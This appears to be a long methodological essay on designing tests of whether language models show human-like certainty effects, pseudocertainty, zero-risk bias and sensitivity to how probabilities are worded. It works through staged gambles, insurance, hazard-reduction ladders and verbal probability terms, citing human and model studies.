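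Indirect evidence suggests that the strongest recent models would answer the staged and reduced versions the same way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) described the same decision in several ways and examined how likely an event had to be before a model would act on it. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the description, and models often required a higher probability when the action was called placing a bet. These differences had mostly disappeared in the strongest models. The study did not include staged decisions, but the staged and reduced versions are also two descriptions of the same decision.

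Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offer an explanation for this kind of stability. They asked OpenAI models from five generations to choose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens of an imaginary currency and an even chance of 20 or nothing. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, as a model would if it compared expected values and took the sure amount in a tie. Answers also became less sensitive to the format of the question. The researchers argue that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased.

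Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared all together or one at a time. The same change had no effect on three other recent models. Claude Opus 5 is therefore a better candidate than GPT-5.6 for showing an effect of staging, although none of these gambles had an earlier stage.

### How written multiplication changes the test

A model that writes out its reasoning can remove pseudocertainty by multiplying the probabilities of the stages. If it writes 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and then compares a 30% chance of $420 with a 25.5% chance of $520, it has turned the staged version into the reduced one. Its answers to those two versions should then agree, even if it still has a certainty effect. If it then chooses by expected value, it will take the riskier option in all three versions.

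A model can also reach the same choice by isolating the last stage and ignoring the first. It calculates that 85% of $520 is $442, which is more than $420, and takes the gamble. Its answer matches that of a correct calculation because the first stage's 30% probability applies equally to both options.

A tester can check whether a model ignores the first stage by offering a sure $200 as an alternative to playing the game. The game is worth at most about $133 on average, so a model that multiplies correctly and isn't risk-seeking will take the $200. A model that ignores the first stage will treat the game as a choice between a sure $420 and a gamble worth $442, and will choose to play.

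The tester can also run two versions of the staged prompt, one giving only the probability at each stage and the other adding the overall chances of 30% and 25.5%. If adding the overall chances closes the gap between staged and reduced answers, the gap probably came from the model's failure to multiply. If the gap remains, the model is either giving weight to the staging itself or reacting to the wording. Running both versions with an immediate answer and with reasoning first would show whether the model multiplies only when it can write out the steps.

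The worked example may need larger prizes for models that choose by expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered even-odds gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, and four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no risk aversion at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the gamble's expected value to get a sure sum. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million.

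The sure $420 is worth 5% less than the gamble's expected value, so GPT-5.6 Sol would probably take the gamble in every version, and the test would not reveal a pseudocertainty effect. With prizes of $4.2 million and $5.2 million, it might take the sure sum when offered the final stage by itself. The tester could then see whether it also takes the sure sum in the staged version. These models may respond differently to an 85% chance than to a 50% chance, so the tester should try several prizes before settling on a pair.

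### Choosing before or after the first stage

Pseudocertainty can occur only while the first stage is still uncertain. Once the player has passed that stage, the $420 is certain, and preferring it is an ordinary preference for a sure thing. The staged prompt therefore has to make clear that the player makes a binding choice before the first stage is played. Writing "you have reached the second stage" instead of "if you reach the second stage" would remove the uncertainty that the test depends on.

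The tester can test the advance choice with a single prompt that describes the whole game, and the later choice with a conversation. In the conversation, the tester explains the game in the opening message, uses a program to make the draw, then tells the model that it has got through and asks it to choose. A chooser is dynamically consistent if it makes the same choice in advance and when the time comes. A model that picks the 85% gamble in advance but the sure $420 after getting through is dynamically inconsistent.

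Some evidence suggests that people's choices depend on whether the random draw that determines if a choice counts has already happened. Reddinger had workers divide tedious counting tasks between two days a week apart, deciding once two days ahead and again on the first workday. He estimated how heavily they discounted the later week relative to the present, where a factor of 1 means no special preference for putting work off. The estimate was 1.009, close to no such preference, when each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect. It was 0.581 when workers knew on the workday that their decision would count.

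That result concerns when to do unpleasant work, so it combines certainty with immediacy. Reddinger also points to a closer parallel in experiments on games, where people pay to punish another player more often when responding to an actual move than when stating in advance how they would respond. He suggests certainty may make revenge more appealing. A staged prompt is like stating a response in advance, while a conversation is like responding to an actual move.

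Besides changing the timing, a conversation adds messages, including the model's own replies, that can affect its later choice. The tester should use the same fixed acknowledgement after every opening message and put the advance choice in a conversation of the same length. The two choices should be in separate conversations, like any other pair of problems.

The tester can write the result of the draw instead of having the program make a real one. A model that reaches the choice receives the same text either way, so its answers will have the same distribution. A real draw would end 70% of conversations before the choice, so collecting 400 answers would take about 1,333 conversations.

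Sampling noise can look like dynamic inconsistency. If a model takes the sure $420 in 60% of replies at both times, its answers will differ in 48% of randomly matched pairs, with equal numbers of switches in each direction. The model is dynamically inconsistent only if the share of replies taking the sure $420 differs between the two times.

### Which principle gives way

In a staged game, anyone with a certainty effect must violate at least one of three principles. Suppose someone takes the sure $420 when offered the final stage alone, but the 25.5% chance of $520 in the reduced version. Reduction requires the same choice in the reduced version and before the staged game begins. Dynamic consistency requires the same choice before the game and after reaching the final stage. Under a third principle, often called separability, the earlier risk of missing the prizes no longer matters once the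 player reaches the final stage, so the choice there should match the choice in the final stage alone.

Together, the three principles require the same choice in the reduced version as in the final stage alone, as does the independence axiom. This chooser answers those two versions differently, so it violates at least one of the principles. Asking for the choice both before and after the first stage is resolved shows which ones it violates.

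| Chooser | In advance | After getting through | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates the last stage | $420 | $420 | Reduction |
| Multiplies out, then changes the plan | $520 | $420 | Dynamic consistency |
| Multiplies out and keeps to the plan | $520 | $520 | Separability |

There is a good case for isolating the last stage. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that if you would take an action whether or not some event occurs, you should take it without knowing. His example was a businessman who would buy a property whichever candidate won an election, so he need not wait for the result. Here, both options pay nothing if the first stage fails, and the chooser prefers the $420 if it succeeds, so the chooser should pick the $420 in advance. A chooser who does this never regrets the plan or pays to change it.

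In 1990, the economist Uzi Segal distinguished two forms of independence. The first requires that adding the same first stage to two gambles not change which is better. The second applies the same requirement to gambles whose probabilities are already multiplied out. A chooser who rejects reduction, and so doesn't treat a multistage gamble as equivalent to its multiplied-out version, can satisfy the first form and violate the second. On this view, isolating the last stage is reasonable, and any error is in the certainty effect itself.

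The objection is that a trader could exploit someone who treats the staged and reduced versions differently. Suppose this person holds a ticket for the staged version of the $420 gamble. The trader redescribes it as a 30% chance of $420, and the person pays a dollar to swap it for a 25.5% chance of $520. The trader then redescribes the new ticket in stages, and the person pays another dollar to swap back, ending up with the original ticket and $2 less.

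The chooser who changes plans can lose money in a similar way, by paying a dollar before the game to switch to the 85% gamble and another to switch back if they get through the first stage. Someone who keeps to the plan avoids both losses, but has to turn down a sure $420 that they would have taken if there had been no first stage. Mark Machina, another economist, defended keeping to the plan in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She preferred a coin toss to simply giving one child the treat, but she has no reason to toss again after that child wins, because the risk the other child has already faced still matters to her.

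The trader's argument against isolation works only if the person accepts that each new description is of the same ticket. Someone who accepts this has little reason to pay to swap, so the argument is strong against anyone who can multiply the probabilities. To interpret a pseudocertainty result in a language model, a tester can therefore ask in a separate prompt for the overall chance of winning the $420. If the model answers 100%, it has misunderstood the game. If it answers 30% but still chooses differently in the staged and reduced versions, it can work out the right probability but does not base its choices on it.

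## Testing for a preference for zero risk

A precaution can also create certainty, by removing a danger altogether. Under expected utility, the last step down to zero has no special value. Suppose someone with wealth W has a probability p of losing L. The expected utility is

p × u(W − L) + (1 − p) × u(W)

and lowering the probability by d raises it by

d × [u(W) − u(W − L)]

The value of the cut doesn't depend on the starting probability p, so a cut from 5% to 0% is worth exactly as much as a cut from 45% to 40%. Risk aversion makes the loss count for more, but equally for both cuts.

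The amount a person would pay to reduce a risk can depend a little on the starting risk, but in the opposite direction from a preference for zero risk. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, derive from expected utility that people should pay less for each further reduction, partly because they are poorer after paying for the earlier ones. Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, found survey respondents who preferred to reduce whichever risk started higher.

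### Two hazards and one budget

Suppose 100 workers face two hazards that cause the same illness. Solvent fumes make 4% of them ill each year and dust makes 10% ill, for a total of 14 expected cases. The factory can afford one of two safety systems. One cuts the solvent risk from 4% to 0%, which leaves 10 expected cases. The other cuts the dust risk from 10% to 5%, which leaves 9. Choosing the solvent system shows a preference for zero risk, because it removes one risk entirely but prevents fewer cases.

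A model could choose the solvent system for reasons unrelated to zero. It might compare the remaining risks, 0% and 5%, and pick the smaller number. It might also prefer a 100% reduction to a 50% one, or apply smooth decision weights like those from Prelec's formula. Another ladder addresses this problem by having the solvent system always cut the risk by four points, but from different starting levels, while the dust system always cuts its risk from 10% to 5%.

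| Solvent risk | Counts cases | Extra value for zero only | Smooth decision weights | Compares remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 0% | Dust | Solvent | Solvent | Solvent |
| 4.1% to 0.1% | Dust | Dust | Solvent | Solvent |
| 5% to 1% | Dust | Dust | Solvent | Solvent |
| 8% to 4% | Dust | Dust | Dust | Solvent |
| 14% to 10% | Dust | Dust | Dust | Dust |

The chooser in the third column counts each prevented case as one and a half when the hazard is eliminated. Only this chooser changes its choice at the first step. With smooth weights, the cut from 4% to 0% lowers the decision weight by 0.118, more than twice the 0.049 from the dust system. The solvent system keeps its advantage until its starting risk is between 5% and 8%. A chooser who goes by percentage reductions behaves almost the same way as one with smooth weights, so this ladder can't separate the two.

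The dust system prevents one more case in every row, so constant noise would produce the same share of answers in each. The bias score can then simply compare the top row with the one below it.

A reasoning model will probably add up the cases and choose the dust system every time. The tester can then vary the size of the dust cut to find where the model changes its answer. If a dust cut must reach six points to outweigh removing the solvent risk, but only four points to outweigh cutting that risk from 4.1% to 0.1%, the model treats reaching zero as worth the prevention of two extra cases.

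### Insurance that might not pay

The oldest experiment on people's preference for zero risk is about insurance. In a 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky described "probabilistic insurance", a policy sold at half the usual premium. If damage happened on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the loss. On an even day, the insurer would refund the premium and the customer would bear the loss. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine having no clear preference between full insurance and none, and 80% turned the policy down.

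A risk-averse person who is indifferent between full insurance and none should want the half-price policy. Such a person has no reason to mind letting a coin toss decide between full insurance and none. If damage occurs, the toss and the policy both give an even chance of paying the full premium and being covered, and an even chance of paying nothing and bearing the loss. If no damage occurs, the toss costs either the whole premium or nothing, while the policy always costs half. A risk-averse person prefers the fixed half, and therefore prefers the policy to the toss.

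Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) tested a version without the refund in *Probabilistic Insurance*, because a bankrupt insurer would be unlikely to refund premiums. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover, but only $500 for a policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire. Under that policy, the yearly chance of an unpaid fire is 1 in 20,000, which costs the owner an average of $6.25 a year, far less than the $200 difference in price.

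Other groups answered similarly. When the policy had the same 1% default risk, 144 students would pay $70 instead of $100 for car insurance, and 75 money managers would pay $750 instead of $1,000 to insure an international investment.

Risk aversion can't explain discounts of this size. Wakker and colleagues show that, unless the loss would be ruinous, an expected-utility chooser should want a discount of about 1%, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Someone with logarithmic utility who would pay $700 for full cover should pay about $693 for the probabilistic policy. Across twenty risk-averse utility functions, some of them extreme, the price never fell below 98.6% of the full-cover price. Prelec's decision weights, by contrast, predict about 77% of the full-cover price for the house, close to the students' 71%.

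In a separate survey, 57 business students also priced a policy that would pay 99% of every claim, which has the same average payout as the probabilistic policy. The median student would pay 95% of the full-cover price for the 99% policy but only 50% for the probabilistic one, because the students disliked the chance of receiving nothing.

All these surveys were hypothetical, so they are easy to adapt. A tester might describe a $90,000 workshop with a 1 in 250 chance of fire, then compare the price a model would pay for a policy that fails to pay 2% of the time with the price it would pay for a fully reliable one. The ratio of the first price to the second should be about 0.98 under expected utility and about 0.72 under the same smooth weights. As with the gambles, the tester finds each price by offering the policy at a series of premiums in separate prompts. The control is a policy that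 pays 98% of every claim.

### Household products and landfills

Viscusi and colleagues measured how much people value reaching zero risk by comparing equal reductions in risk, the last of which eliminated it. Interviewers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in North Carolina showed about 1,500 people either an insecticide priced at $10 or a toilet cleaner priced at $2. Each product caused two kinds of injury, with 15 of each per 10,000 bottles. Respondents stated how much more they would pay for a version that reduced both risks by 5, 10 or 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles. The difference between the average amounts for successive reductions gives the value of each additional reduction of 5.

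| Cut in both risks, per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

The value falls on the second step, as expected utility predicts, then jumps on the last. In each group, between 59% and 75% of respondents valued the last step more than the one before it and at most 11% valued it less, so the jump isn't due to a few extreme answers.

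The same data contain a choice much like the one between solvent and dust. Insecticide buyers without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate all 15 inhalation poisonings, or $1.85 to eliminate all 15 skin poisonings. They would pay only $1.37 to cut each type from 15 to 5, although that would prevent 20 poisonings instead of 15.

They valued removing both kinds of poisoning at $3.78, about the sum of the two separate amounts, so they did not pay a further premium for a product with no risk at all. The extra value seems to come from removing a named risk, even when another remains. A tester can therefore change what counts as "zero" by listing hazards separately or together.

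Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) studied a public decision in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*. They sent a questionnaire to company heads, economists, environmentalists, judges, legislators and waste experts, and more than 400 replied. One question described two leaking landfills, which would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in a larger city and 4 in a smaller one, and asked respondents to rank three clean-up plans.

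| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial clean-up of both | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Total clean-up of the smaller site | 8 to 6, or 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 6, or 5 |
| Focus on the larger site | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

When all three plans prevented six cases, 18% of respondents ranked total clean-up best. When it prevented only five, 42% did not rank it worst. Baron and colleagues count both figures as a zero-risk bias, which is generous, because people ranking the plans at random would put total clean-up first a third of the time and avoid putting it last two-thirds of the time. The 11% who ranked it best although it prevented fewer cases are stronger evidence, but even some of those answers could be mistakes. These results are much weaker evidence than the insurance and product surveys provide.

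### Complete protection against half the danger

The vaccine problem, which the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1982, describes the same overall reduction in risk in two ways, only one of which includes a risk that falls to zero. A disease is expected to strike 20% of the population. One group of respondents read about a vaccine that protects half the people who take it. Another group read that two strains cause the disease, each striking 10%, and that the vaccine gives complete protection against one strain and none against the other.

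Both vaccines lower a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of respondents said they would take the one that fully protected against a single strain, and 40% said they would take the one that partly protected against the whole disease. The first vaccine gives complete protection only if the person encounters the strain it covers, so this is also a case of conditional certainty.

The problem suits reasoning models because correct arithmetic gives the same answer for both descriptions. The tester should put each vaccine in its own prompt with the same drawback, such as two days of fever, and compare how often the model accepts each one.

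### Sensible reasons for wanting zero

Viscusi and colleagues give three reasons why people might pay extra to remove a risk completely. One is that eliminating the risk ends the worry and the effort of thinking about it. Another is that people may believe a small risk is larger than stated but accept a stated risk of zero. The third is prospect theory's decision weights.

Only the decision weights conflict with expected utility. Peace of mind is a real benefit that a chooser can reasonably count alongside the cases prevented. Doubting the figures can be sensible too. A worker who thinks the 4% solvent risk is really 7%, and that both dust figures are also three points too low, will expect the solvent system to prevent seven cases and the dust system five. People do tend to overestimate rare dangers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on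 Protective Behavior*, report that respondents who estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones.

Removing a hazard may also save money later, because a factory without solvent fumes can stop testing for them. Some respondents may doubt that a measure will work at all. Horowitz and Carson found that concern about the government's effectiveness influenced their respondents' answers.

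A prompt can rule out each of these reasons with a sentence.

| Reason for wanting zero | Sentence that removes it |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the figures | The percentages come from complete records and are exact. |
| Doubt that the measure works | Either system is certain to reduce the risk by the stated amount. |
| Saved monitoring costs | The factory will keep testing for both hazards, at the same cost, whichever system it installs. |
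| Relief from worry | The workers do not know about the hazards and will never learn which system the factory chose. |

The same sentences have to appear in every row of the ladder, including the rows that never reach zero. Removing them one at a time then shows which reason mattered. If the model prefers the solvent system only when the monitoring sentence is missing, the saved costs probably explain its choice, so the choice is not evidence of a preference for zero risk.

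The story can also give respondents other reasons to prefer a plan. The two landfills served different cities, so a respondent could have chosen a plan because it seemed fairer. Using the same 100 workers for both hazards avoids this. An infectious disease would be a poor choice for the ladder because eradicating it also protects people in later years.

### Indirect evidence from language models

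Two tests of older language models bear on the question, but neither offered a choice between removing one risk and reducing another.

*An Unexpected GPT-3 Decision in a Simple Gamble*, an informal online post, asked text-davinci-002 whether it was better to raise the chance of winning a prize from 0% to 5% or from 5% to 10%. The model gave more than 90% of its probability to the move from 5% to 10%, apparently regardless of the size of the prize. Both moves add the same expected gain, but people might be expected to favour the move from 0% to 5%, which is worth more than twice as much as the other under smooth decision weights.

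That looks like the opposite of giving special weight to the end of the scale, but there are simpler explanations. The model may have just picked the higher final probability, 10% over 5%. If it also chose between losses by comparing final probabilities, it would pick the lower risk, which would look like a preference for zero risk. The order of the options may also have affected the choice, since the printed question listed the preferred answer second and the post does not mention swapping them. The post's writer suggests that the model may have misunderstood "improvement", and a commenter noted that text-davinci-002 was often extremely confident for no apparent reason.

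*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions with stated scoring rules. A correct answer earned points and a wrong one usually lost them. Models could avoid risk altogether by declining to answer, which scored zero for certain. A simpler version replaced the questions with a pure gamble on one of four boxes, worded in 100 different ways.

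Declining is the best choice when a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. Under this scoring, the models declined 93 to 99% of the pure gambles but only 6 to 42% of difficult science questions. When a correct answer earned four or eight points and a wrong one lost only one, even a random guess had a positive expected score, yet the models declined some of the science questions.

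Choosing a sure zero over a favourable gamble could reflect a preference for certainty, but ordinary risk aversion would also produce that choice. Neither can explain why the models also declined some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty, since guessing could not leave them worse off. A tester would need to know how often a model declines when there is no penalty before treating any other refusal as avoidance of risk.

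Declining the gamble also always removes the whole risk, so the task has no partial reduction for comparison. Wu and colleagues varied the points at stake but not the size of the reduction. Letting the model give up points to lower the chance of a penalty could turn their gamble into a zero-risk test. In one prompt, giving up one point would cut the chance of losing 20 points from 5% to 0%, and in another it would cut the chance from 10% to 5%. Both cuts save one point on average, so a model that maximizes expected points has no reason to accept one offer and reject the other.

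## Restating probabilities as percentages, frequencies and words

A prompt can describe a sure payment as "$3,000 guaranteed", "$3,000 with certainty", "a 100% chance of $3,000" or "$3,000 in 100 out of 100 draws". These phrases all state the same probability, so under expected utility theory the choice between them should make no difference. But a model may have learned to respond to a word like "guaranteed" as well as to the probability, in which case the wording causes part of an apparent certainty effect.

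### Separating the word from the number

In the printed example in *Instructed to Bias*, the wording changes along with the probability. The safer option is "$3000 with a 25% chance, $0 with a 75% chance" in the scaled problem and "$3000 with certainty" in the sure problem. The sure version replaces the percentages with a word and omits $0, while the gamble mentions $0 in both problems. A model that simply avoids options mentioning $0 would therefore shift toward the safer option in the sure problem without weighing any probabilities.

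Some prompts in *Instructed to Bias* state probabilities and others percentages, but the paper combines both formats into one certainty score per model. Its public code can regenerate the prompts, so anyone could rerun the open models and score each format separately.

A better design crosses the wording of the sure option with the number format of the gamble.

| Wording of the sure option | Format of the gamble |
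|---|---|
| $3,000 | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| $3,000 guaranteed | 0.80 probability of $4,000 |
| $3,000 with certainty | 4/5 chance of $4,000 |
| 100% chance of $3,000 | 80 of 100 balls win $4,000 |
| 100 of 100 balls win $3,000 | |

Pairing each entry on the left with each entry on the right gives 20 prompts, and the tester asks each prompt in both option orders. The scaled problem has no sure option, so it needs only the four number formats.

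Some made-up log-odds of choosing the sure $3,000 show how to read the results.

| Sure option | Gamble as a percentage | Gamble as balls |
|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed" | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| "100% chance" | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Compared with "100% chance", the word "guaranteed" adds 0.7 to the log-odds of choosing the safer option in both columns of the table. Writing the gamble as a percentage adds 0.2 in both rows. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the safer option in the scaled problem are −0.2 with percentages. A tester who used only "guaranteed" would report a difference of 1.8 between the problems, and 0.7 of that would come from the word "guaranteed". If "100% chance" increased safer choices only when the gamble was also written as a percentage, the model would be responding to the matching format.

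The tester can also use the word "guaranteed" to describe an option that isn't sure. "You are guaranteed a 25% chance of $3,000" is true but adds no information to "a 25% chance of $3,000". If a model chooses the first version more often, the word makes the model more likely to choose an option even when the outcome isn't certain.

The closest evidence on current models comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who wrote 37 equivalent versions of a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. One version replaced "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", and another described the sure amount as a lottery with one outcome. Across the 80% of versions that varied least, the switching point did not move for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, and it moved by 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by 0.86 tokens, on a gamble worth 10. Some of that movement may be chance,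 because the switching point also varied when Claude Opus 5 was given the same prompt repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

The zeros are reassuring, but the test could miss small effects because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens. A chooser who gave a sure payment 10% extra weight would value 9 tokens at 9.9, still take the gamble, and switch to the sure payment at 10, just as a chooser who gave it no extra weight would. Leaving out the most variable fifth of the rewrites could also have removed the wordings that affect choices.

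### Percentages, decimals, fractions and frequencies

People respond differently to the same number when it is written in different formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less likely than "1 in 20". It adds that readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes ratio bias, in which a ratio seems bigger when it is written with larger numbers. People can even judge 9/11 (about 82%) to be smaller than 10/13 (about 77%).

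Frequencies can also make people more accurate. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that typically more than 80% of people commit it when asked about probabilities in a well-known problem, but only 20 to 40% do when asked how many people in a group fit each description.

Published tests of ratio bias in language models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether models share it. This matters because a model that misreads fractions can appear to show a certainty effect. The scaled 1979 problem, written in "1 in x" form, offers a 1 in 4 chance of 3,000 or a 1 in 5 chance of 4,000. A model that mistook 1 in 5 for the better chance would choose the 4,000. The sure problem contains no such comparison, so the same model might well take the sure 3,000 there, and its answers would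 then match the human majority's in both problems.

A fixed denominator prevents this. The table restates three steps of the earlier ladder, giving the chance of 3,000 first and that of 4,000 second.

| r | Percentages | Decimals | Fractions in lowest terms | Winning balls out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 80% | 1, 0.8 | 1/1, 4/5 | 1,000, 800 |
| 0.99 | 99%, 79.2% | 0.99, 0.792 | 99/100, 99/125 | 990, 792 |
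| 0.25 | 25%, 20% | 0.25, 0.2 | 1/4, 1/5 | 250, 200 |

Fractions in lowest terms are the riskiest format because their denominators change from step to step. Decimals should have the same number of digits throughout. A model that compared only the digits after the point could judge 0.792 to be larger than 0.8, so 0.8 should be written as 0.800.

Another problem with frequencies is that the word "times" can be ambiguous. "You win $4,000 80 out of 100 times" could suggest that the player gets 100 tries. Over 100 independent plays, the average payoff has only about a 9% chance of falling below $3,000, so even a cautious chooser could reasonably prefer the gamble. Describing one draw from a bag of 100 balls avoids the ambiguity.

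The lists of past payoffs that Ge and colleagues used are also a kind of frequency format, but lists of that length can't reliably distinguish certainty from near-certainty. With a 99% chance of winning, a list of 20 payoffs contains no failures 82% of the time, and a list of 100 contains none 37% of the time. A list with no failures is identical to the list for a sure prize.

A prompt can state either the chance of winning or the chance of not winning. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests models on such pairs, including "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". It deliberately avoids near-certain outcomes, using probabilities from 20% to 80%, so it can't show whether a model treats "a 1% chance of nothing" differently from "a 99% chance of winning", the comparison a certainty test needs. To counter framing effects in people, *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*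 recommends always stating both chances. For a sure option, that means writing "a 100% chance of $3,000 and a 0% chance of $0".

### The number behind "almost certain"

A verbal probability term leaves the reader to supply the number. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated the numbers seven models supplied by having them choose between two lotteries with a $100 prize. One lottery gave the chance of winning as a number, and the other used one of 14 terms from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

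The stated chance ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, and each model faced each choice 256 times at a temperature of 0.7. The term's numerical equivalent is the stated chance at which the model picks each option half the time. If a model chose the stated chance in 64 replies at 85% and in 192 replies at 95%, linear interpolation would put the equivalent at 90%.

| | Almost certain | Highly likely | Likely | Unlikely |
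|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier study | 95% | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.8% | 67.9% | 57.5% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.7% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6% | 55.0% | 42.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.5% | 95.1% | 65.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 70.8% | 50.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 61.3% | 45.7% | 2.5% |

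Models can therefore give very different numerical equivalents for the same phrase. Wang and colleagues describe the equivalents as broadly consistent with human judgements, which somewhat overstates the agreement. Most models are close to the human figure for "almost certain", but six of the seven put "highly likely" at least 19 points below the human figure for that phrase.

The method's one real advantage is that risk aversion and distorted decision weights can't affect the equivalent. Both options offer the same $100, so any sensible chooser prefers whichever has the higher chance of paying it.

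In the printed prompt, the stated chance is always option K and the verbal chance is always option U, so a model that favours the letter K will produce numerical equivalents that are too low. Qwen2.5 7B usually chose a 5% chance of $100 over a "likely" $100, which more plausibly reflects a habit or a failure to understand than its interpretation of "likely". The prompt also included some of the model's earlier decisions, which could have influenced later ones.

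The percentage equivalents for "almost certain" are least precise above 95%, the range that matters most for a test of certainty effects. Four models have equivalents in that range, but the highest stated chance was 95%. The figure of 97.5% for Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-5 mini is what interpolation would give if a model never chose the 95% chance and the calculation assumed that it would always choose 100%. This is probably the highest value the method can give, so it shows only that the equivalent is above 95% for both models.

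In an early version of the experiment, which came closest to testing a sure option in words, Qwen2.5 7B chose a 15% chance of $100 over an option described as "extremely certain" to win $100. Wang and colleagues dropped these longer phrases because the results were unstable. Describing a sure option only in words is therefore risky, at least with small models, because a model that doesn't recognize the option as certain can't show a preference for certainty.

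### A sure $3,000 against an "almost certain" $3,100

A small difference in the probability a model assigns to a phrase can reverse its choice. A 99% chance of $3,100 has an expected value of $3,069, so a model that maximises expected value takes it over a sure $3,000. If the prompt instead calls the chance "almost certain" and the model treats that phrase as 95%, the expected value falls to $2,945 and the model takes the $3,000. The choice changes only because the model and the tester interpret the phrase differently, but to the tester it looks like a preference for certainty over higher expected value.

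The break-even probability is 3,000 ÷ 3,100, or 96.8%. Based on the estimates above, Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Qwen models would assign the phrase a probability well below that. The estimates for the models near the ceiling are too close to 96.8% to tell which side they fall on.

The tester first measures which numerical probability the model treats as equivalent to "almost certain". To do this, the tester offers "almost certain to win $100" against stated chances between 80% and 99.9%, in small steps near the top of that range, and swaps the options and their labels. If the equivalent is 95%, the tester then runs three choices.

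| Alternative to a sure $3,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of $3,100 | $3,069 |
| "Almost certain" to win $3,100 | $2,945, at the model's equivalent |
| 95% chance of $3,100 | $2,945 |

If the model takes the sure $3,000 equally often against the second and third alternatives, the phrase had the same effect as the number 95%. If it takes the sure $3,000 more often against the phrase, then pairing a vague option with a sure one has a separate effect. Comparing only the first two alternatives would not separate this effect from the misreading.

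A test for a certainty effect still needs a scaled problem, but English has no phrase for a quarter of "almost certain". The tester has to switch to numbers and offer a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 23.75% chance of $3,100.

The percentage equivalent to a phrase, as inferred from a model's choices, can differ from the model's interpretation of the phrase. A model might define "almost certain" as 99% but still choose a gamble with a stated 96% chance because that figure is precise. Asking for the phrase's meaning in a separate prompt would show the difference.

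People seem to discount vague probabilities. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 200 people in the UK to set the lowest price at which they would sell lottery tickets that paid either 200 pence or nothing. Some saw the chance of winning as a number, from 1% to 99%, and others saw phrases from climate reports, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". One round counted for real money.

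The group that saw probabilities in words set lower prices for tickets with a medium or high chance of winning. This held even among people who translated the phrases into the intended numbers, so misreading can't fully explain it. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the rest to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the exact odds. People with this dislike will favour a sure payment over a "virtually certain" one more than the difference in probability warrants, even without a certainty effect.

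### Prospect-theory estimates with words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues then tested whether stating probabilities in words changes a model's apparent attitude to risk. They used 35 choices between lotteries from an economics experiment and fitted prospect theory to the answers. The three fitted parameters describe how quickly the value of money levels off, how much weight losses get, and how probabilities are weighted (γ). When γ is 1, decision weights equal the stated probabilities, and when it is below 1, they are distorted in the usual human direction. In the original experiment, γ was 0.685 for people.

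With numerical probabilities, the fit met Wang and colleagues' standards for five of the seven models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers then replaced the percentages with verbal terms in the five open models' prompts. The parameter for the value of money stayed fairly stable in most of these models, but the other two parameters changed more. The table gives γ.

| Model | Numbers only | Words in the safer option | Words in the riskier option | Words in both |
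|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
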